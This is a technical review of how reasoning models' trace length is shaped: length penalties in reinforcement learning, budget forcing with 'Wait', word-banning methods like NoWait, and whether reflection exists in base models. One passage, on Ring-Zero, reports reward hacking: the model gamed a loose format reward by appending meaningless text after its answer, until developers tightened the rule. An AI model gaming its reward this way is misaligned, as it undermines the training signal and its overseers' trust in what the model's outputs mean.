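| C: wrong, 4,000 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.63 | 0 → −0.90 | 0 → −0.33 |
| D: wrong, 10,000 | 0 → −1.00 | −0.5 → −1.26 | 0 → −0.90 | 0 → −0.33 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces A and B equally. Both penalties shift the reinforcement toward A, and Kimi's also gives the two wrong answers different advantages. On the harder question, the linear penalty gives B a lower advantage than either wrong answer, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

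### Why hard problems suffer

*Think Dense, Not Long* calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward more on problems that need more tokens. A smaller γ would protect B on the harder question, but the penalty would then have little effect on easy questions, where models repeat themselves most. Kimi's formula avoids this problem because doubling every length leaves λ unchanged.

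*Think Dense, Not Long* also describes a problem it calls dilution of the length baseline. Correct responses should be compared with other correct responses, but a wrong answer enters the group's average with a length deduction of zero. In the example with the original lengths, A and B average 4,000 tokens, so the linear penalty should give A a bonus of 0.2 and B a deduction of 0.2. The two wrong answers add zeros to the average and lower the baseline to 2,000 tokens, so A gets no bonus, B loses 0.4, and each wrong answer gains 0.2 relative to the group. (These figures are before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.) More wrong answers lower the baseline further, so the distortion is greatest on hard problems.

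Kimi's penalty has its own weakness on hard problems. If all four responses are wrong, only Kimi's term provides a signal. The longest response gets −0.5 and the other three get 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.73 and +0.58. So on questions the model never solves, training would only discourage its longest attempts. This may explain why the penalty slowed learning early on, when wrong answers are most common.

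GRPO's division by the standard deviation also causes trouble on easy questions. Arora and Zanette consider a group in which every response is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest response gets an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The α cancels out, so a tiny penalty affects training as much as a large one, much as with DeepSeek's language-consistency term. When Arora and Zanette trained with this division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

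### Remedies and their results

Arora and Zanette's remedy was to leave out the division and compare each reward with the average of the others in its group. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes another method, DRPO, which normalizes correct and incorrect responses separately. This directly addresses the diluted baseline, because wrong answers no longer affect how correct ones compare with each other.

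O1-Pruner uses constrained optimization to minimize length without lowering accuracy. Luo and colleagues turned the accuracy constraint into the λ term in their reward. The bonus for a correct answer is large on hard problems, where the original model was rarely right, and small on easy ones, where the length term matters more.

But a fixed λ only penalizes lost accuracy and doesn't enforce the condition. With λ = 2 and a problem that the original model solved 20% of the time, a wrong answer at half the original length scores 2 − 1 + 2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.6. Luo and colleagues use this reward directly as the advantage, so training would reinforce that short wrong answer, though much less strongly than a correct answer of the same length, which scores +2.6.

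The table shows results for both methods and for Chen and colleagues' preference training. Arora and Zanette's figures are approximate and come from a distilled R1 model with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Model | Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one re-check kept | QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500 | 2,408 → 1,331 | 93.0% → 92.8% |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 4,000 → 2,800 | down 1% |
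| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 14,000 → 9,000 | down 2% |
| O1-Pruner | Marco-o1 | MATH | 1,156 → 657 | 73.8% → 77.5% |
| O1-Pruner | QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH | 2,191 → 1,385 | 90.6% → 91.0% |

Not all of these savings come from the penalty. Arora and Zanette found that responses on MATH500 and AIME also got shorter when they trained with α = 0, which rewards only correctness. Compared with that run, training with α = 0.2 cut tokens by 77% on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. This is good evidence that their penalty adapts to difficulty, since the largest cuts were on the easiest problems. Likewise, shorter reasoning may not explain Marco-o1's gain in accuracy, because O1-Pruner's reward also trains the model to be correct.

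L1 learned to control its length well, missing the requested length by about 3% on average in mathematics, though the error reached 20 to 40% on other subjects. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same base model trained without length targets, and L1-Exact, the version that aims for the target itself, was about one point behind. Aggarwal and Welleck had trained all three models with a limit of 4,000 tokens because they lacked computing power, while the base model had originally been trained with 24,000. Their comparison therefore shows that length targets do little harm to a model already limited to short responses, but not how they would affect a model allowed longer ones.

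L1 also did well at short lengths. L1-Max averaged 46.2% across four sets of competition problems with 720 tokens per response, while a non-reasoning Qwen model of similar size averaged 41.0% with 752. The training seems to have taught L1 to make better use of a small number of tokens, as well as to stop sooner.

*DAPO* added one change at a time and tested each on AIME 2024. Ignoring cut-off responses entirely, which removed a badly designed penalty, raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Adding a better, gradual penalty later helped less, raising accuracy from 38% to 41%. Because each change built on the previous ones, that three-point gain may not carry over to another recipe.

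*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) made the penalty depend explicitly on difficulty by applying a length reward only to easy problems. The reward compared the length of each correct response with the average for correct responses in its group. Responses became much shorter, while accuracy stayed close to the original model's. Accuracy held up partly because the researchers chose the version of the model with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than one point on a validation set. Simply lowering the maximum length during training barely shortened the responses.

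*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also penalizes length more on simple questions. It gives any response that exceeds the length limit a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. The researchers introduced this rule after finding that about 10% of the model's responses were abnormally long because of excessive repetition.

Evaluations also need to cover hard problems, because a model can save tokens by not thinking at all. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines a test of simple questions, where it counts thinking tokens, with a test of harder ones. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B answered 96.3% of the simple questions correctly and would have scored close to ideal on a test of easy arithmetic, but it answered only 14.9% of the hard questions correctly. Its overall score was 25.8, because the benchmark takes the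 harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low.

Even a well-tuned length penalty treats all tokens alike. *Know When to Stop* argues that such a penalty doesn't distinguish a long derivation from a long series of re-checks, and instead looks for places in the trace where the answer begins to drift.

### How much is redundant, and why

In May 2026, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured redundancy by cutting traces short. They divided each correct trace into steps and, after each one, forced the model to stop thinking and answer. If N is the number of steps and k is the earliest step after which the forced answer is correct, then

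redundancy = 1 − k/N

If a trace has 20 steps and the model answers correctly when forced to answer after step 4, the trace is 80% redundant. Zhai and colleagues measured redundancy this way in 1,880 correct traces from four models: R1, its 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model, QwQ-32B, and a thinking version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights. Average redundancy on GSM8K and MATH500 ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half the traces needed only their first step.

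These figures probably overstate the waste. A first step often mostly restates the problem, so a model that answers correctly after one step may have been able to answer with no written reasoning. Zhai and colleagues don't report results for zero steps. They also stop at the first correct forced answer, which could be a lucky guess that the next few steps would have changed. When they gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o-mini, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%, including a drop from 91% to 31% for Qwen3 on MATH500.

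Redundancy was lower on harder problems, falling from 71.5% to 58.9% for R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for the distilled model between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH500. Even on the hardest problems, about half of a correct trace came after the point where the model could have given the right answer, though it may not have been able to tell that the answer was right.

Zhai and colleagues also sorted all responses on MATH500 into ten groups by length. R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short responses and fell to 44.4% in the longest group, while Qwen3 still scored 84.4% in its longest group. This comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of length than the within-problem comparison in *Thoughtology*. The reported lengths also contain an error somewhere, because Qwen3's longest group averages 8,898 words, too many to fit within the stated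 limit of 8,192 tokens.

Zhai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this redundancy. In their setup, a problem requires K successful moves. At each step the model can stop, write something that makes no progress, or attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p. It earns a reward of 1 if it has made at least K successful moves when it stops, and 0 otherwise. They claim that under this reward, no strategy with a finite average length can be optimal, and conclude that rewarding only correct answers makes overthinking inevitable.

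The theorem fails as stated. A model could attempt moves until K of them have succeeded and then stop. It would succeed with probability 1, which no strategy can beat, and would take K/p steps on average, or six steps when K = 3 and p = 0.5. This strategy requires the model to know when it has succeeded, but so does the strategy used in the proof. If the model could not tell, every additional attempt would raise its chance of being right, and the conclusion would be much more plausible.

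A reward for correctness alone permits overthinking but doesn't require it, because a model that solves the problem and then writes a thousand useless steps earns the same reward as one that stops once it has the answer. Other features of the training determine whether responses grow. In Arora and Zanette's run without a length penalty, responses got shorter.

*Ring-Zero* (July 2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a model with a trillion weights by reinforcement learning without example traces. As training continued, the model's responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that it already answered correctly on the first try. The developers call this "length inertia" and attribute it to a training loss that gives longer responses more credit, a type of bias that researchers had also examined in GRPO. They conclude that training needs an explicit control on length.

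The developers also found a cause of growth in length that was unrelated to reasoning. When they read the raw text, they saw that the model was exploiting a loose format rule by adding meaningless text after its final answer. They tightened the format reward so that a response had to end immediately after the answer, and used the stricter rule in every stage of training. A penalty on total length would also have discouraged this text, but it would have penalized every token of useful reasoning just as much.

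## From January 2025: adding "Wait" to keep a model thinking

Length penalties shorten traces by retraining the model. At the end of January 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, showed that software could also control the length of a trace while the model was writing it. The method, called budget forcing, can cut a trace short, but it became known for making traces longer. When the model is about to stop thinking, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue.

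### How budget forcing works

A reasoning model ends its trace by generating a special marker, then writes its answer. Because the marker is a token, decoding software can insert or block it.

When the trace reaches a maximum length, the software stops the model's thinking by inserting the marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then answers from what it has worked out so far.

To keep the model going, the software suppresses the marker when the model is about to generate it and appends "Wait" to the trace. The model continues as if it had written the word itself. The software can do this several times.

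In the paper's example, the model s1-32B has to count how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, counts 2, and generates the marker that ends its thinking. The software replaces the marker with "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts again, and gives the correct answer, 3.

The word "Wait" adds no information about the problem. When it helps, it is because "wait" usually comes before a recheck in the traces the model learned from. The software adds the word whether or not the first answer was right, so the model also rechecks correct answers and can change them to wrong ones.

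The method adds "Wait" at inference time, and s1-32B was trained without reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. The model learned its reflective style by imitating those traces, whereas R1-Zero came to use "wait" often while being rewarded for correct answers.

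### Cutting the trace short

The part of budget forcing that stops a model's thinking has become a routine software feature. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes a counter that forces the end-of-thinking marker once a trace has used up its token budget. If the model is mid-line, it gets an extra 10% to finish the sentence.

Forcing a model to stop thinking can raise its scores a great deal when the token budget is tight. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) limited the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-4B to 4,000 tokens per question. On GPQA Diamond, it ran out of tokens in 96% of its responses, usually before giving an answer. Closing the trace and prompting for an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points on that test, 14.5 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and 8.9 on AIME.

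The reasoning before the cutoff was the same in both conditions, so these gains come from letting the model answer. GPQA questions have four answer options, so guessing alone would earn about 25%. Still, the model evidently had a usable answer to many questions well before it would have stopped on its own.

### From 15 problems to 17

The half of the method that kept the model thinking attracted more attention because it seemed to make the model smarter. On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 50.0% without intervention and 56.7% with repeated extensions. Accuracy leveled off after about six extensions, and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

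The improvement is two problems out of 30, from 15 correct to 17. This is weak evidence that the extensions help, even in the best case, where they changed the outcome on only those two problems. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both would be improvements a quarter of the time.

The evidence that the word "Wait" itself matters is weaker still. Muennighoff and colleagues compared different strings, extending the model's thinking twice with each. "Wait" scored 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and suppressing the marker without adding anything all scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

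*s1* also reports a contrary result. When Muennighoff and colleagues let the model write freely and resampled until a response fit under a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. Their explanation is that short responses tend to be the ones where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and attempts to recover from them.

The two results are compatible because one compares different responses and the other extends the same response. But they show that choosing a training target by looking at traces can be misleading. Someone who looked only at the unconstrained samples would have concluded that the model should think less.

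### Is "Wait" the right word?

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) ran the comparison in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, with enough samples to detect differences of a few points. They used three distilled R1 models, forced up to three continuations per response, and sampled 64 responses to each AIME problem. Besides the words from *s1*, they tried the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" and a new token they trained to keep the model thinking.

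The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 and GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K. Standard errors are 0.6 to 0.9 points on AIME and at most 0.6 on GSM8K-Platinum.

| Test | Model | No forcing | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Instruction | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen 1.5B | 23.9 | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
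| AIME 2024 | Llama 8B | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 78.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 7B | 88.8 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 94.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 78.4 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 93.8 |

"Wait" improves scores on the easier test by two to six points. On AIME, the test *s1* used to argue for the method, it clearly helps only the Llama model. "Hmm" does about as well as "Wait" throughout, so the gap between them in *s1* was probably noise. Surprisingly, directly instructing the models to do what "Wait" is supposed to make them do hardly helps. One possible reason is that their training data included thousands of traces containing "Wait" but rarely, if ever, had such an instruction in the middle of a trace.

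Ringel and colleagues tested whether a trained token could work better than any existing word. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They added a token to the vocabulary, started it with the embedding of "Wait", and used GRPO to adjust only those numbers. In each training rollout, the software could replace the end-of-thinking marker with the new token at most once, and the model then continued. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in the required box.

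In one example, a farmer's chickens lay 252 eggs a day, and he sells them at $2 a dozen. The 1.5-billion-parameter model first calculates his weekly income as $7,938. After the new token, it writes "no, let me try that again" and gets the correct answer, $294. The words that most often follow the token also tend to introduce a check or reconsideration.

The token's advantage on GSM8K looked much larger at first, when Ringel and colleagues graded answers with a program that looked for a particular format. By that measure, the token raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 66.0% to 80.9%. When a language model graded the answers that the program couldn't parse, the gain shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6. With the new token, the model had learned to box its answers, as the reward required. Under the strict grading, "Wait" appeared to lower accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%, because the model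 boxed fewer answers after it. Automatic grading could therefore give the wrong sign for the effect of such interventions.

Other tests have also found little special about "Wait". In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, including models without reasoning training. According to The Story Thailand's *SCBX Group secures five AI research paper acceptances* (2026), they found that accuracy did not rise in proportion to the extra thinking, and that common words such as "Let" or "Perhaps" often worked better than "Wait". Neither word signals a mistake, so if they work as well, much of the benefit must come from making the model continue rather than from cueing it to doubt its answer.

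### When more thinking stops helping

*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted several models with phrases such as "Wait" and "Think more" on several tests. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues describe the same decline, along with unstable behavior when reasoning runs very long, and propose a decoding method to prevent it.

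*Does Thinking More Always Help?* explains the rise and fall with a simple probabilistic model, in which extra thinking makes the outputs more variable. A one-dimensional picture shows how greater variability can look like better reasoning. Suppose a model's answers form a bell curve of width σ, centered at a distance d from the correct answer. The density of answers at the correct point is proportional to

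(1/σ) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

This increases until σ equals d and decreases after that. A consistently wrong model will therefore give the right answer more often as its answers spread out, even though the center of the curve hasn't moved. Once σ exceeds d, further spread makes the right answer less frequent.

If extra thinking mainly adds variety, starting over should add variety too. The study split the same number of tokens among several independent traces and took the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens, this gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending one trace. Voting only works when answers can be compared exactly, but it is the right baseline for adding "Wait" because a developer could use the same tokens for new attempts.

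Forcing models to keep thinking usually lowered their translation scores. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted one "wait" when a model was about to stop. They tested eight models with two token budgets and four quality scores, for 64 comparisons. The traces grew, often by 100 to 200 tokens, but 55 of the 64 scores fell. The scores are related, so this is weaker evidence than 55 independent drops would be, but the direction is clear.

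Li and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to stop is a meaningful signal. These models may also have had little to gain from more thinking, since their translations barely improved after about 100 tokens of it. But when Li and colleagues gave mid-sized models their own finished draft and asked for a corrected version, 500 to 1,000 tokens of thinking reliably improved it. So a model may revise well when it has a complete draft and a clear task, yet make a translation worse when only "wait" is added to its reasoning.

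Zavidnyi and colleagues tested adding "Wait" on a model whose responses had become too short. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, capping each rollout at 4,000 tokens and counting unfinished rollouts as wrong. The trained model did far better than the original within 4,000 tokens. But with 64,000 tokens available, it scored about 30 points lower than the original on AIME because it still wrote short responses, averaging about 5,000 tokens compared with the original's 27,000.

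If the trained model had only learned to stop too early, making it continue should have recovered some of the loss. The researchers removed its final answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They infer that training had compressed the reasoning itself. That may be right, but the four extensions added only about 2,700 tokens, so the forced traces were still far shorter than the original model's. Because appending "Wait" did not bring back long reasoning, the experiment did not test how this model would perform if it wrote for 27,000 tokens.

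### Banning the words

If adding "Wait" does little for some models, perhaps they don't need the word. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) suppressed "Wait" and similar words entirely, a method they call NoWait.

They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split its traces at blank lines, and picked out the most frequent words. The list of 17 includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again", and also "now", "other" and "any", which don't signal much reflection. For each model, they then found every token that contains one of these words and removed accidental matches by hand, since "know" contains "now" and "distribution" contains "but". During decoding, the software gives the banned tokens such low scores that the model almost never picks them.

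Wang and colleagues report that traces became 27 to 51% shorter without a loss of usefulness. That range pools text, image and video tests. The text results, averaged over five runs, are more modest.

| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy (length) | AIME 2024 accuracy (length) | AIME 2025 accuracy (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.25 → 95.50 (−30%) | 73.33 → 71.33 (−16%) | 66.67 → 68.00 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.00 → 96.00 (−28%) | 70.00 → 69.33 (−26%) | 59.33 → 62.67 (−23%) |
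| Qwen3-32B | 97.50 → 96.67 (−13%) | 81.33 → 83.33 (+2 points, −16%) | 66.67 → 64.44 (−14%) |

Five runs of AIME's 30 problems make 150 responses, so a difference of two points is three responses. These models evidently lost little accuracy without the words. The gains on AMC are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues counted responses that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens as wrong, so some of the gains may come from responses that would otherwise have reached it.

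Traces shrank the most for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images. They became 40 to 60% shorter, and the model's accuracy fell on all four image tests, by 1.8 to 7.25 points. Accuracy fell the most on the test where the traces shrank the most. QvQ-72B-Preview also lost accuracy on all four tests, by up to 4 points.

Even when NoWait banned these words, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution to one AMC problem and checked its final numbers against both original equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. This is a single, chosen example, but it suggests that some checks still happen without the words that usually introduce them. It also means that NoWait can't be used to measure how a model would do without any checking.

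On AIME 2024, NoWait preserved the accuracy of one older model, QwQ-32B-Preview, better than O1-Pruner, which trains the model with a length penalty. NoWait cut the average response from 8,979 tokens to 5,764 and left accuracy at 42.0%. O1-Pruner had slightly improved the same model on MATH, but on AIME 2024 it cut responses to 4,289 tokens and accuracy fell to 33.3%. Because O1-Pruner removed more text, the comparison doesn't show which method would do better at equal length.

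Some models did worse without the words. Wang and colleagues applied NoWait to smaller Qwen3 models, which have 4 to 14 billion weights and learned to reason by distillation. Their scores fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, scored about the same as before. Wang and colleagues argue that a distilled model depends on the form of the traces it copied. That is plausible, but Qwen3-32B is also more than twice as large as any of the others, and size alone might explain the difference.

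### "Okay" as a switch

The start of the trace offers better evidence that these words get their effect from training data. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that many reasoning models open their thinking with "Okay", as do the traces developers use to train new models. They measured attention, which is roughly the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next. In Qwen3-8B, "Okay" received more attention from later tokens than any other part of the opening did.

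Yang and colleagues also changed the opening and measured the effect, because high attention doesn't prove that a token matters. Qwen3-8B can skip its thinking if the prompt supplies an empty thinking section. In this mode, it scored 21.3% on three years of AIME problems. When they added "Okay" after the empty section, it scored 55.3% and wrote "wait" 19,360 times, up from 447. In the ordinary thinking mode, it scored 71.6%.

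The word has to match the model's training data. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% when "Okay" was added after an empty thinking section, but only 82.2% with "We", about the same as with no thinking. For DASD-4B-Thinking, whose traces usually begin with "We need", adding "We" raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. So "Okay" works because the model has learned to associate it with a certain kind of text, and "Wait" probably works in much the same way.

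The format Yang and colleagues call Mid-Think combines an empty thinking section with "Okay" and produces traces of intermediate length without any training. On MATH500, Qwen3-14B scored 92.1% with 2,589 tokens in this format, compared with 94.4% and 4,904 tokens in full thinking mode.

### Back into training

Researchers eventually used both halves of budget forcing in reinforcement learning. Ringel and colleagues had already used forced continuations to train their token. Zavidnyi and colleagues used forced answers to address the length-cap problem. In their standard run with a cap of 8,000 tokens, the trained model beat the original by 41.3 points on AIME at 8,000 tokens but trailed it by 22.3 points at 64,000.

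In another run, they closed each unfinished trace and gave the model up to 120 more tokens to answer. A long rollout could now earn the full reward, so training no longer discouraged length itself. This largely removed the loss at 64,000 tokens, but also most of the gain at 8,000. Much of that gain had apparently come from learning to finish in time, which was unnecessary once the model was forced to answer.

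Yang and colleagues used their trigger in training by starting each rollout in the Mid-Think format. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tested it in its ordinary thinking mode. Shorter rollouts cut the training time from 54 hours to 46, about 15%. Accuracy on AIME was 69.8% after training in the ordinary format and 72.4% after a separate run with Mid-Think. They describe this in the abstract as an improvement from 69.8% to 72.4%, which is easy to misread as a comparison of the model before and after training. The table gives the full comparison.

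| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | Tokens per response | Count of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 71.6% | 16,847 | 40,342 |
| GRPO, ordinary thinking | 69.8% | 13,330 | 34,701 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 72.0% | 18,980 | 34,585 |
| GRPO, Mid-Think | 72.4% | 15,318 | 44,142 |

Mid-Think raised accuracy by 0.8 points over the released model, less than one problem out of the 90 in the test. Most of the reported improvement is there because ordinary training made the model worse. The pattern is stronger for Qwen3-4B, which fell from 68.7% to 61.1% with ordinary training and reached 69.6% with Mid-Think. Training without thinking did nearly as well on AIME for both models, so the trigger word can't explain all of the improvement. How often the models wrote "wait" doesn't explain the scores either, since two of the Qwen3-8B runs used it almost equally often but scored 2.2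 points apart.

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to a lack of exploration. They say the fine-tuned model's thinking follows such a fixed pattern that its rollouts differ little, and that Mid-Think disrupts this pattern. The length cap could also explain the damage. They stopped rollouts at about 16,000 tokens, while the released model already averaged 16,847 tokens on AIME. If the training problems were anywhere near as hard, the cap would have penalized many ordinary rollouts, as it may have done in R1-Zero's training. The model's responses did become about a fifth shorter after training. Mid-Think rollouts start out shorter, so fewer would reach the cap. Training in the ordinary format with a cap of 32,000 tokens would help separate the two explanations, though it would take more time than the eight hours that Mid-Think saves.

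## February and March 2025: was the reflection new, and did it lengthen responses?

In February and March 2025, researchers found reflective text in base models that had had no reinforcement learning. They also found features of the training algorithms that can lengthen responses whether or not the model reflects more. These findings cast doubt on two conclusions many readers had drawn from DeepSeek-R1-Zero: that reinforcement learning had created its reflection, and that reflection had made its responses longer.

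### Reflection in base models

In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, published less than three weeks after R1's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several families. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is), then searched the responses for words that signal reflection. They report that every family except Llama-3.x already used such words. Qwen2.5 models wrote "recheck" and "rethink", while DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". They suspect that these differences come from the pretraining data.

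They left "wait" off their list because base models often produce off-topic text, where "wait" may have nothing to do with checking a solution. This makes their count more trustworthy, but it also leaves out the word DeepSeek used to characterize the aha moment.

The February post didn't cover DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero. In March, the same group ran that model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's own template and found that it reflected too (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

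For this study, they counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini flagged it, because each method makes mistakes. For example, the keyword search flagged "increase k and check again", which was just an instruction for the next step. They also dropped the keyword "try again", which they had counted in February. With the new list, they found that Llama models often wrote "think again", so the exception for Llama may be less clear-cut than it first seemed.

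Such caution is justified. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a panel of experts label 60 sentences written by the open model OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because that model labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second language model's labels roughly matched the experts'.

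### Superficial self-reflection

Base models' reflection often didn't improve their answers. In responses from a Qwen2.5-Math model, Liu and colleagues saw reflection that confirmed a correct answer, corrected a wrong one, turned a correct answer into a wrong one (x = 12 became x = 4), or repeated itself without reaching an answer. They call reflection superficial when it doesn't lead to a better solution.

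For the smallest Qwen2.5-Math model, most of the reflective keywords appeared in wrong responses. The model's low accuracy weakens this evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it at 33.0% on MATH500 with the same template, so most of anything the model wrote would appear in wrong responses.

They tested R1-Zero more carefully by taking questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampling 100 responses to each, and comparing those with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. But R1-Zero scores 95.9% on MATH-500, so many of these questions probably left little room for improvement. The model may also reflect more when an attempt is going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is.

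### Where the habit comes from

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI looked for reflection in 40 partly trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an earlier open model. The researchers gave each checkpoint a solution with a planted error, added "Wait," and checked whether it still reached the correct answer. They used six sets of problems, and the checkpoint recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 pairings of checkpoint and problem set. One recovery is a low bar for sets with hundreds or thousands of problems, but accuracy also rose with the amount of pretraining.

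The models had more trouble fixing their own mistakes, recovering at least once in 154 of 240 combinations. On GSM8K, pretraining compute correlated strongly with how often they pointed out their own errors (0.75) but only weakly with how often they fixed them (0.26).

Essential AI also examined what "Wait," contributes. On GSM8K-Platinum, accuracy with the word was close to

e × (accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy with nothing added)

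where e is the share of responses that acknowledge an error. The word therefore seems to help only when it gets the model to admit a mistake.

In these tests, the researchers supplied the word "wait", but Kou and colleagues studied where models get it when they write it themselves. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. The accuracy of one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, while the model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. The exception, a small Qwen3 model, reached 0.29 uses per 1,000 tokens.

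Models usually learn to write "wait" from their training data. OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell slightly.

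They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", which brought its use of the word to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. An outcome reward evidently doesn't increase the use of "wait" for its own sake. The uses learned in fine-tuning may have had little to do with checking, which would explain why dropping them didn't hurt accuracy.

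R1-Zero looks more like OLMo-3 than like the Qwen runs, since its base model sometimes wrote "wait" and training made the word common. But the models that Kou and colleagues trained or traced through reinforcement learning had at most 32 billion weights, and a much larger model might behave differently. *Ring-Zero* lists self-verification among the behaviors that emerged spontaneously in its trillion-weight model. Whether that behavior was new depends on how often the base model already verified its work.

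### Why amplifying a habit can still matter

The evidence from base models contradicts the popular story that reflection appeared from nowhere more than it contradicts DeepSeek's own conclusion. In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained checkpoints have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock it.

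*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a body of work in which base models catch up with their trained versions when they get enough attempts at each problem. That suggests training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. This is still useful, because a behavior that a model shows once in a hundred responses is of little use to someone who asks a question once. R1-Zero's AIME score rose sharply because training made solutions likely on the first attempt.

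Backtracking could become more common during training simply because it earns reward on the training questions. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that training made models use reasoning patterns with high success rates more often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes barely changed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a small model could already use several reasoning patterns, and reinforcement learning trained it to match the pattern to the problem. When one type of problem dominated the training set, the pattern that suited it became much more common.

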